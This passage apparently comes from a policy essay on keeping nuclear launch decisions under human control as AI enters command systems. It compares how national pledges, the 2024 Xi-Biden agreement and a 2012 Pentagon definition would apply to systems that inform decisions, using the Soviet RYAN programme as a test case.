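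Scharre and Depp welcome the 2024 agreement between Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control as a first step, and Chatham House suggests extending it to every nuclear-armed state. Nazir and Imtiaz object that the agreement covers only the final decision to launch, not the systems that inform that decision. An article in War on the Rocks similarly argues that errors could spread unnoticed through command systems even with people in the loop.

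States have not agreed on what human control means. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2025) found little clarity about definitions or national positions. Russia opposes putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define it. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to apply or enforce the principle of human control. In September it still considered the principle necessary but insufficient.

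The Chinese and Indian pledges concern the decision itself, so they would probably not cover a system that shaped leaders' beliefs weeks before a crisis. The Russian wording is too vague to tell. The American, British, French and Pakistani wording might cover such a system, because an estimate of an enemy's intentions can be critical to informing a nuclear decision. But none of the quoted texts specifies how long before the decision "informing" begins, or what the person in the loop must do. A Pentagon definition from 2012 requires a human operator to select and authorise targets, which has no clear meaning for a monthly score. RYAN would have complied even on the broadest reading, because officers chose what to report, people in Moscow decided what it meant, and only a few political leaders could release the weapons.
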